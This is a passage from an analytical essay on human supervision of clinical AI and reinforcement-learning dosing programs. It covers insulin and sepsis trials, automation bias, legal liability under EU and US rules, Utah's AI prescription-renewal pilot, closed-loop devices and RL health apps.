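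There is, however, a good argument for supervising the AI Clinician now. No trial has shown that its doses are better than doctors' own, so L may be zero, in which case patients lose nothing when a doctor rejects a safe recommendation. A trial showing that its doses are better would weaken this argument, because patients would then lose some benefit when doctors overruled the program.

### Supervised insulin dosing

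Supervision has worked more smoothly in diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built an RL program from the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. One part predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other learned to choose doses by practising on those predictions, and was also trained to stay close to doctors' prescriptions. It was scored on each glucose reading, up to seven a day, and any reading below 70 mg/dL received the lowest possible score.

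The team compared the program's doses with those of an expert panel before using it to guide treatment. The program's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. By this measure, a senior doctor could still improve on the program, but a junior doctor who overruled it would more often move the dose away from the experts' choice. Closer agreement with experts does not necessarily mean better results for patients.

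In a 2022 trial at Zhongshan Hospital, the program recommended doses for 16 inpatients with type 2 diabetes for up to five days. The doctor in charge reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could adopt or reject each one. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose | 11.1 mmol/L (200 mg/dL) | 8.6 mmol/L (155 mg/dL) |
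| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had a severe episode of low glucose. But the trial had no control group, and the patients were in a specialist ward eating standard meals, so their glucose might have fallen under ordinary care too. The trial also doesn't show whether the doctors' supervision made a difference, because the tenth of recommendations they rejected may have been dangerous or merely different from their usual practice.

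An earlier stage of the same project gives some reason for caution. Three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the program's plans at the bedside, then reviewed them again at least two weeks later, after working with the program. The second time, they were willing to adopt 77.5% of the plans, a much larger share than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust. That trust is appropriate if the program is good, but familiarity can also make doctors less likely to notice when a program's plans are bad.

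### A larger insulin trial

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an insulin program at three Shanghai hospitals, including Zhongshan. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2023 RL trial, but it's uncertain whether both trials tested the same program. Ying and colleagues don't describe their program as RL, and they attribute it to a different earlier paper. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, calls it "machine learning-driven". Ying and colleagues published their results later, but they began screening patients in October 2021, almost nine months before the RL trial started.

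The trial assigned 75 patients to doses recommended by the program and confirmed by a doctor, and 74 to doses chosen by senior endocrinologists. Over five days, glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL 76.4% of the time in the program's group and 73.6% in the endocrinologists' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count the program as no worse than the specialists if the interval excluded a loss of 6 points or more, which it did. Neither group had readings below 40 mg/dL.

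Doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, or 98.9%. With so few rejections, the trial was close to a test of the program alone, so its result gives some support for letting the program act with less supervision. It is much weaker evidence that supervision works. If 2% of the recommendations had been unsafe, or about 15, the doctors would have caught at most eight of them. They may have rejected so few because almost all the advice was good, or because they had stopped checking it carefully. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't deliberately include any bad advice.

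Supervising insulin dosing is easier than supervising sepsis treatment for several reasons. Doctors agree on the target glucose level, and a finger-prick test shows within hours whether a dose was too large. They can usually correct low glucose quickly with sugar. In the 2023 trial, doctors needed to attend to the program only twice a day, and both trials excluded patients with acute complications of diabetes.

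Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* is a registry entry for another trial, set in wards where the supervising doctors may know less about diabetes. The trial randomises 140 patients to AI-assisted or doctor-chosen doses. In August 2025 the entry listed it as recruiting. The entry doesn't specify whether the program uses RL.

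### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it conflicts with one's own judgement or the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. The medical experiments below concern image reading and language models, not RL.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They graded each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a grade that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these supposed AI grades were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

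| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. These results don't show how often radiologists would miss errors in practice, because the AI was simulated and nearly a third of its later suggestions were wrong.

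The radiologists did much worse with wrong advice than the intensive-care doctors did with unsafe doses. One likely reason is that the unsafe doses were extreme, whereas a mammogram grade can be wrong without looking absurd. If so, the 83% figure may be a poor guide to how well doctors would handle doses that are only moderately wrong.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, adds that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is hard to check. This is worrying for sepsis treatment, where doctors cannot independently confirm the best dose. The review also cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than with no advice.

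Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of doctors using ChatGPT to diagnose fictitious patients. NEJM Clinician reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% chose to consult the chatbot. Participants given suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions.

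Doctors don't always copy what an AI tells them, however. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations. If doctors had adopted the chatbot's assessments, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but the researchers found no systematic difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary use. It doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error, since similar notes could also mean that the chatbot mostly suggested what they would have written anyway.

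### Alert fatigue and loss of skill

A hospital could add software that warns supervising clinicians about suspicious recommendations. But clinicians who receive too many needless warnings may start to dismiss them all, a problem called *alert fatigue*. Zhao warns that both automation bias and alert fatigue can harm patients even when the model is accurate on its own.

Suppose the warning software flags 90% of unsafe recommendations and 10% of safe ones. If 2 in 100 recommendations are unsafe, it will produce 1.8 correct warnings and 9.8 false ones for every 100 recommendations. An intensive-care unit with 20 patients and a decision for each every four hours would get about 14 warnings a day, about two of them correct. A doctor who had rightly dismissed the last six warnings might well dismiss the seventh.

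Clinicians who supervise an automated system can also lose the skills they need to supervise it. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, note that human factors research has linked badly designed automation to complacency, loss of practice and excessive alerts.

The best-known medical evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also concerned image recognition, not RL.

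If something similar happened with drug dosing, a doctor who had spent years approving a program's doses might no longer judge doses reliably, and so might catch fewer unsafe ones than the doctors in the simulation did. A hospital would notice this only when the program failed, unless it periodically tested its doctors without the program.

### When a supervisor makes results worse

Wider research on people working with AI gives reason to doubt that adding a human always helps. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many tasks and kinds of AI, not just medicine or RL. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination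 tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Suppose, for example, that a program is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%. If the doctor overrules the program in a fifth of cases, regardless of whether it is wrong, together they will be right 88% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80%), which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone. To do better than both, the doctor would have to overrule the program mainly when it was wrong.

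*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also found, in a trial of 50 doctors, that they gained little from access to a language model that scored higher than they did. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises the trial, doctors with access to the model had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. But a model that does well on written cases like these may do less well with patients.

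These findings count against premise 5 only where the program is better than its supervisor. Nobody has shown that it is in sepsis. In insulin dosing, the comparison with the expert panel suggests that the answer may depend on the supervisor's seniority, since the program came closer to the panel than junior doctors did, but not as close as senior doctors did.

### Designing better supervision

One argument in defence of supervision is that most experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' result and found that most had left out features that help people learn, such as telling them how their decisions turned out. Studies that provided this feedback had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with better performance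 than either partner achieved alone when people also received feedback, and with worse performance when they didn't. The researchers call for experiments that vary feedback directly, because the studies that provided it may also have differed in other ways.

If good supervision depends on feedback, insulin dosing is much easier to supervise than sepsis treatment. A doctor who overrules the program at breakfast can see from the patient's glucose before lunch whether she was right. In sepsis, the patient may die two weeks later for reasons unrelated to the dose, so even an attentive doctor could supervise the program for years without learning when to trust it.

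Other proposals change what the supervisor sees. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which doctors see the language model's usual accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This could direct their attention to the doubtful cases, but only if the signal is reliable. An RL program trained on confounded records may assign high confidence to the very doses it gets wrong.

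Hospitals could also have doctors choose a dose before they see the program's, as in the sepsis simulation. This would keep doctors in practice and give them an independent figure to compare with the program's. But it would lose most of the time the program saves, and it wouldn't resolve the mysterious oracle dilemma. Festor and colleagues suggest limiting junior doctors' use of some tools to settings where senior advice is available.

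Such measures need testing as part of the system. Zhao recommends recording how the program presents its advice, how doctors can override it, how quickly they respond and how they escalate a problem. A hospital that records only what proportion of recommendations its doctors adopt can't tell whether they agreed after careful thought or weren't paying attention. It could find out by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation, with safeguards to ensure the dose never reaches a patient, and counting how many the doctors catch.

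## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

A doctor can be held responsible for a program's doses even if she catches few of its errors. Some people think this is reason enough to keep a doctor in charge, since premise 4 of the case against full autonomy is that someone must answer for the treatment. But a doctor can also be blamed for a dose she had no way to check.

### Who answers for a harmful dose

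Suppose an RL program recommends too much vasopressor for a patient with sepsis, the doctor approves the dose, and the patient loses several fingers. The developers chose a reward that counted only survival. The hospital connected the program to records that left out an earlier dose. The doctor could have refused the recommendation. Each had partial control over the result, and each can blame the other two. The developers can also say that they never wrote a rule prescribing this dose, because the program learned how to choose doses from thousands of past cases.

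A malpractice claim generally requires that the patient suffered harm, that the doctor departed from the standard of care, and that this error caused the harm (Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues, 2024, *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*). The standard of care is what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the same resources.

Breach of the standard of care and causation are both hard to prove in sepsis. Competent doctors choose such different doses that only an extreme one clearly departs from the standard. Causation is difficult because many patients die whatever treatment they receive. If a faulty policy raises mortality from 40% to 50%, then 40 of every 50 patients who die would have died anyway, so the chance that the policy caused any particular death is only 20%. A court that asks whether the policy more likely than not caused each death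 would reject all 50 claims, even though the policy caused ten of the deaths. The same problem protects a careless doctor, but a program is used in many hospitals and can log all its advice, so a regulator is more likely to find a pattern of harm.

Terranova and colleagues divide responsibility by the kind of error:

| What went wrong | Who may be liable |
|---|---|
| The professional made an error unrelated to the AI | Physician |
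| The AI gave a wrong recommendation | Those who trained or programmed it, perhaps with the organisation that bought it |
| The device failed | Producer, perhaps with the organisation that bought it |
| The professional did not use AI when it was possible and necessary | Physician, healthcare facility or both |
| The professional misused the AI or misread its results | Physician, healthcare facility or both |

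The vasopressor overdose fits both the second and last rows, because Terranova and colleagues count passive acceptance of a wrong output as an error in using AI. Their scheme covers only AI that works alongside a clinician. If the program had acted alone, no doctor could have misread its results, and the claim would have been against the developers, the producer or the hospital. Removing the supervisor could therefore make it clearer who should pay, which weakens accountability as an argument against autonomy.

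### The supervisor as a "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that doctors may end up taking the blame. Fotheringham and Smith (2024), in *Accidental injustice*, similarly argue that the structure of negligence law in England and Wales makes courts likely to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by defective software, even though the software shared in the decision. They call for professional guidance and for lawmakers to consider risk pooling, in which several parties share the cost of compensation.

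An article on the legal website Mondaq describes the concerns of Medical Protection, a non-profit organisation that supports healthcare professionals. A doctor who rejects good advice could face an allegation of negligence if the patient does badly, and one who follows bad advice could be blamed for following it. This adds a legal risk to the mysterious oracle dilemma. If doctors expect more blame for an unusual dose than for a conventional one, they have a reason to reject every surprising recommendation, including those that would have helped.

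It would be fairer to hold the doctor responsible only for what she could have noticed. She should answer for approving a massive overdose, but not for a moderate error within the range where specialists disagree, or for a fault that shows up only across thousands of patients.

Healthcare provider groups in the United States make a version of this argument. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because, they say, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this outcome. Their reasoning is sound when the problem is a badly chosen reward, but less so when it is a fault in the hospital's own records.

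### European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body has to assess the device before sale, which would apply to a program that doses vasopressors. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
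- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The last requirement is awkward for vasopressors, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse if the infusion suddenly stops. A safe state would probably mean holding the current dose and calling a doctor.

Nothing in this list obliges a doctor to approve each dose. Under Article 14, oversight should suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so the article allows for systems with different levels of autonomy. Legislators wrote a requirement for human confirmation before any action into the same article for some uses, but not for drug doses. For example, if a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

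A level 2 dosing system, which a doctor watches continually, could therefore comply. So could a level 3 system if its overseer could step in quickly enough. Level 4 is hard to reconcile with Article 14 because, without human backup, there may be nobody to override the program. The EU's separate Medical Device Regulation also permits automatic treatment, but it puts devices such as closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, which means strict assessment.

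The Act's transparency duties mainly benefit the hospital. Under Article 13, the developer must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures, and must make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output. Patients have a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions, but only for a separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes emergency triage but not drug dosing by a medical device.

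A program may keep learning without a new assessment if the developer specified the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them, because such changes don't count as a substantial modification.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The GDPR already applies, and it gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. One exception is explicit consent, which a patient in septic shock is often too ill to give.

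### United States

Federal law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it advises a health professional, doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on that advice. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency considers, among other factors, how far a professional can independently evaluate the output and act on it.

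The AI Clinician would have difficulty meeting the last condition, because its policy table doesn't give a doctor the reason for a dose. A program that directly sets the infusion pump is not exempt, because it doesn't advise anyone. It would be a device and would need the FDA's authorisation. The law therefore allows autonomous dosing only after the manufacturer has shown the FDA evidence for it.

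The agency's 2023 guidance on *physiologic closed-loop control* explains what such evidence might include. It applies to machines that adjust treatment automatically in response to measurements from the patient's body. The FDA recommends that manufacturers analyse what happens when a sensor fails, test how the controller responds to different patients, and provide a fallback mode in case automatic control can't continue safely. The FDA has already authorised systems that adjust insulin automatically. But the guidance fits the AI Clinician less well, because it is written for machines that control a measurable quantity, such as glucose or blood pressure, and the AI Clinician has no such target.

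Programs that change after approval come under a third set of rules. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's guidance on these plans for AI, first finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the program, testing it and releasing the update.
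3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

For example, the developer of a sepsis program could plan to retrain it every year, test each version on records from three other hospitals, and withhold any version that recommended more hazardous doses than the last. The plan could not extend the program's purpose from setting doses to deciding when to withdraw treatment.

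The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates. In practice, the testing suits a program that developers update in separate versions, not one that revises its policy after every patient.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since the winter of 2025–26, a pilot in Utah has let a program from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, suspending the rule that only a licensed professional can prescribe. The program uses language models rather than clinical RL, so the pilot tests removing the doctor but does not test a learned treatment policy.

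A 2024 Utah law lets the state waive some of its own rules for a limited trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of one such trial. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and it can be extended once, by up to a year.

The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The program checks a national database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it leaves the decision to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

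Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injectables. Some of the remaining drugs can cause serious harm, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are on the list attached to the agreement.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
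|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the signed agreement sets the total at 250 patients. The drug list has at least nine classes, so checking 250 prescriptions in each would have required at least 2,250 checks.

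If doctors found no serious error in 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80 (at 95% confidence). After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 1 in 400. These figures are averages over all the drugs, and a sample of 250 patients contains little evidence about any one of them. The agreement defines the phases by the number of patients, not by the version of the software. Doctronic could therefore update the program after phase 1, and the new version's renewals could go out without doctors checking any of them first.

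### What the reviewing doctors found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases during its first five months. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

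For every 100 requests, the program would therefore approve 72. The first doctor would question six or seven of these, and about two would satisfy neither doctor. If a doctor's approval were not required, those two would go to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure is biased in the program's favor. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second doctor might have rejected some of the renewals that the first accepted. Both doctors relied on the information that the program had collected, so they could easily overlook a question it should have asked. They also worked for Doctronic, though the state has since begun an independent review.

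Doctors considered 31% of the cases the program referred to them for clinical reasons unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save doctors' time, but might also let through more that they would have questioned.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its program and the doctors as posing minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

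### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members. The members had learned of the pilot only after it started. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

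The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the program had to show consistent safety before moving to phase 2. This addresses the charge that patients were in immediate danger, but not the objection to phases 2 and 3, when renewals would go out before any doctor had seen them.

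The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the Utah broadcaster KSL a more specific reason for concern. He often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months, and blood thinners become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The program asks about recent illness, but the patient may forget the ulcer or not see why it matters. Two weeks after the refusal, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, which might reveal such a diagnosis. Doctors also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so it is fairer to compare the program with ordinary renewals than with full consultations.

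The state has since made some concessions. It set up a joint working group with the board and removed some drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

### Who is liable in Utah

The agreement partly addresses the liability sink. Each renewal names a prescriber, who may have had no contact with the patient, and the state will not take action against that person's licence merely because they are named. Patients keep their right to sue Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the program to the same standard as a doctor.

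This puts more of the responsibility on the company that controls the software. But the protection concerns professional discipline, and the agreement leaves patients' other legal remedies unchanged, so patients might still sue the named prescriber, even though that person may not have made the decision.

A newer Utah pilot has the same feature. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that can start treatment with any of eight acne creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name although no person writes it. Doctors check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10% a month. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

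### Whether the FDA has to approve it

Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives regard the program as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Some experts told KSL that it is software that directly affects medical care, which would put it under the FDA. The exemption for decision support is unlikely to help the company if doctors stop approving renewals, because the program would then be acting for patients instead of advising a professional.

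The FDA's position has been unclear. In January 2026 it declined to comment, saying the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July a spokesperson told KSL that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic would not say whether it had asked for permission.

The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the agency proposes assessing risk by how autonomously a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper gives prescribing medication as an example of a fully autonomous function, which suggests that the agency may come to treat programs like Doctronic's as devices. The agency is also considering whether to model an evaluation on how physicians obtain their credentials, and whether to accept more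 uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

The discussion paper creates no new requirements. In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November that the FDA had received hundreds of comments, which it intends to turn into formal guidance.

Doctronic advertises that it has the authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop", but it had not used that authority by October 2026. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. Utah is expanding its tests. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second company's renewal program, August AI, which will also start with review in advance and move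 to review afterwards. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) adds that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded work, so future evidence may depend less on the companies' own doctors.

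## Where and under what conditions some autonomy is acceptable

Machines already adjust insulin, ventilator support and anaesthetic drugs without a doctor approving each change, but few of them use RL. Most RL that acts on people without approval chooses phone messages, which can do little harm. Trials of both kinds of system give some idea of what makes autonomy acceptable.

### Machines that adjust treatment

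An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control program that receives a new reading about every five minutes. Most of these programs use conventional control engineering. A common method, *model predictive control*, forecasts glucose over the next few hours from equations for how the body handles insulin and sugar. It finds the series of doses that would keep the forecast closest to a target, gives only the first dose, and recalculates at the next reading. Engineers supply the target and the form of the equations, so the program doesn't have to learn a policy by trial and error. The wearer usually tells the system about meals and can switch to manual control at any time.

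*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) tested one system by assigning 112 people to automated insulin delivery and 56 to a sensor and pump without it. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% with automated delivery and stayed at 59% without it. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody had severe low glucose, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any RL policy for sepsis.

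Festor and colleagues gave SmartCare/PS, software that helps wean patients off ventilators, as their example of level 3 autonomy. It follows written rules and does not learn. Every few minutes it checks the patient's breathing rate, breath size and exhaled carbon dioxide, then adjusts the ventilator's support. When the patient needs little support, it advises staff to consider taking her off the ventilator. Staff make that decision and can change the settings themselves.

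The value of autonomy depends partly on how good the human alternative is, which may explain why trials of SmartCare/PS have had mixed results. *A Multicenter Randomized Trial of Computer-driven Protocolized Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation* (Lellouche, Mancebo and colleagues, 2006) compared it with usual weaning in 144 patients. The median duration of weaning was three days with the software and five days without it. Rose, Presneill and colleagues (2008) found no such reduction among 102 patients in an Australian unit, where each patient had a specialist nurse and there may have been little delay for the software to remove.

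In closed-loop anaesthesia, a program adjusts the flow of an anaesthetic such as propofol to keep the bispectral index near a target. This index is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor calculates from the brain's electrical activity. An anaesthetist watches and can take over. Most of these controllers use conventional methods, but Moore, Pyeatt and Doufas (2014) tried reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*. Their program controlled the index in human volunteers more accurately and steadily than earlier controllers had, but this comparison relied on published figures because the study had no comparison group. Volunteers also don't lose blood or react to a surgeon's incision, so controlling the drug during an operation could be harder.

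Even vasopressors can be automated in some settings. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 38 patients having abdominal surgery to have their norepinephrine adjusted by a conventional controller or by hand. Blood pressure was too low for about 1% of the operation with the controller and about 22% with manual adjustment. An anaesthetist chose the target pressure and stayed in the room. The AI Clinician has a much harder task because it has no target pressure to maintain.

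### Where closed-loop trials are concentrated

In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) classified 8,532 AI trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. Only 184 of them, about 2%, tested systems that can change treatment without a person having to review each decision. Rokach calls these systems level 4, but many have a human backup, so most would rank lower on Festor and colleagues' scale.

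Glucose control accounts for 125 of the 184 trials, and anaesthesia or sedation for 10. The rest include oxygen for premature babies, mechanical ventilation, vasopressors during surgery and brain stimulation after a stroke. Rokach points out that these fields have a stable physiological signal that can serve as continuous feedback. Glucose control has also had three decades of engineering work and has an established route to approval in the United States.

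The counts are approximate. Language models did most of the classification from registry entries, and the paper elsewhere puts the number of glucose trials at about 130. Registration shows only that someone planned to test a system, not that the system worked.

One registered trial goes further than Moore and colleagues' study. It randomises patients having a surgical abortion to ciprofol, an anaesthetic, dosed either by an RL program or by experienced anaesthesiologists. The program controls the infusion from induction to recovery, and no anaesthesiologist takes part in its dosing decisions. Some RL policies keep adapting during use, while locked ones don't. Rokach describes RL as continuously adaptive and therefore closer to a learning agent than to an ordinary medical device, which fits only the first kind. How this program should be tested depends heavily on whether it learns during the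 operation.

### Messages and support chosen by RL

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes the app's first trial, in which 37 inactive but healthy adults used it for 42 days. Five times a day, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending each person a suggestion. In the second trial, which lasted 90 days and enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure, an RL program decided when to send suggestions, and nobody approved individual messages.

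The program's reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the 30 minutes after each decision. Going from 100 steps to 200 therefore counted as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which keeps very active users from dominating what the program learns.

*Did we personalize?* (2023) uses the records of 91 HeartSteps users to examine whether the program adapted to individuals. A program that acts partly at random will seem to favour different situations for different users by chance, so the paper reruns the trial many times on simulated users to see how much apparent personalisation chance could produce. Similar checks would be useful for any medical RL program advertised as personalised.

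*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that even when messages are harmless, a program can explore only so much, because people who receive too many may start to ignore them or give up the app. The users, technology and messages have also changed over four HeartSteps deployments, so a policy from one may not suit the next. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) proposes preparing for each new deployment with simulated users, built from the activity records of about 1,500 people and refined with data from earlier deployments.

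Oralytics, a program for people at risk of dental disease, decides twice a day whether to send a prompt to brush. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain how it works. A sensor in an electric toothbrush records brushing, and every Sunday the program updates its policy with all participants' data. Its reward is:

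R = Q − C

Q is the quality of brushing after the decision. C is a penalty for sending a prompt when the person has recently received many, and it is larger if she has also been brushing well. Without C, the program might send a prompt that helps today but makes her more likely to ignore later ones.

The program uses a form of *Thompson sampling*, so the more likely a prompt is to help, based on the data, the more likely the program is to send it. Trella and colleagues also kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1, so that researchers could compare what happened when the program sent one with what happened when it didn't.

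According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), 79 people used Oralytics for 70 days each between September 2023 and July 2024. The trial can estimate the effect of individual prompts, but because everyone received the program, it cannot show whether people with Oralytics brushed better than people without it. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

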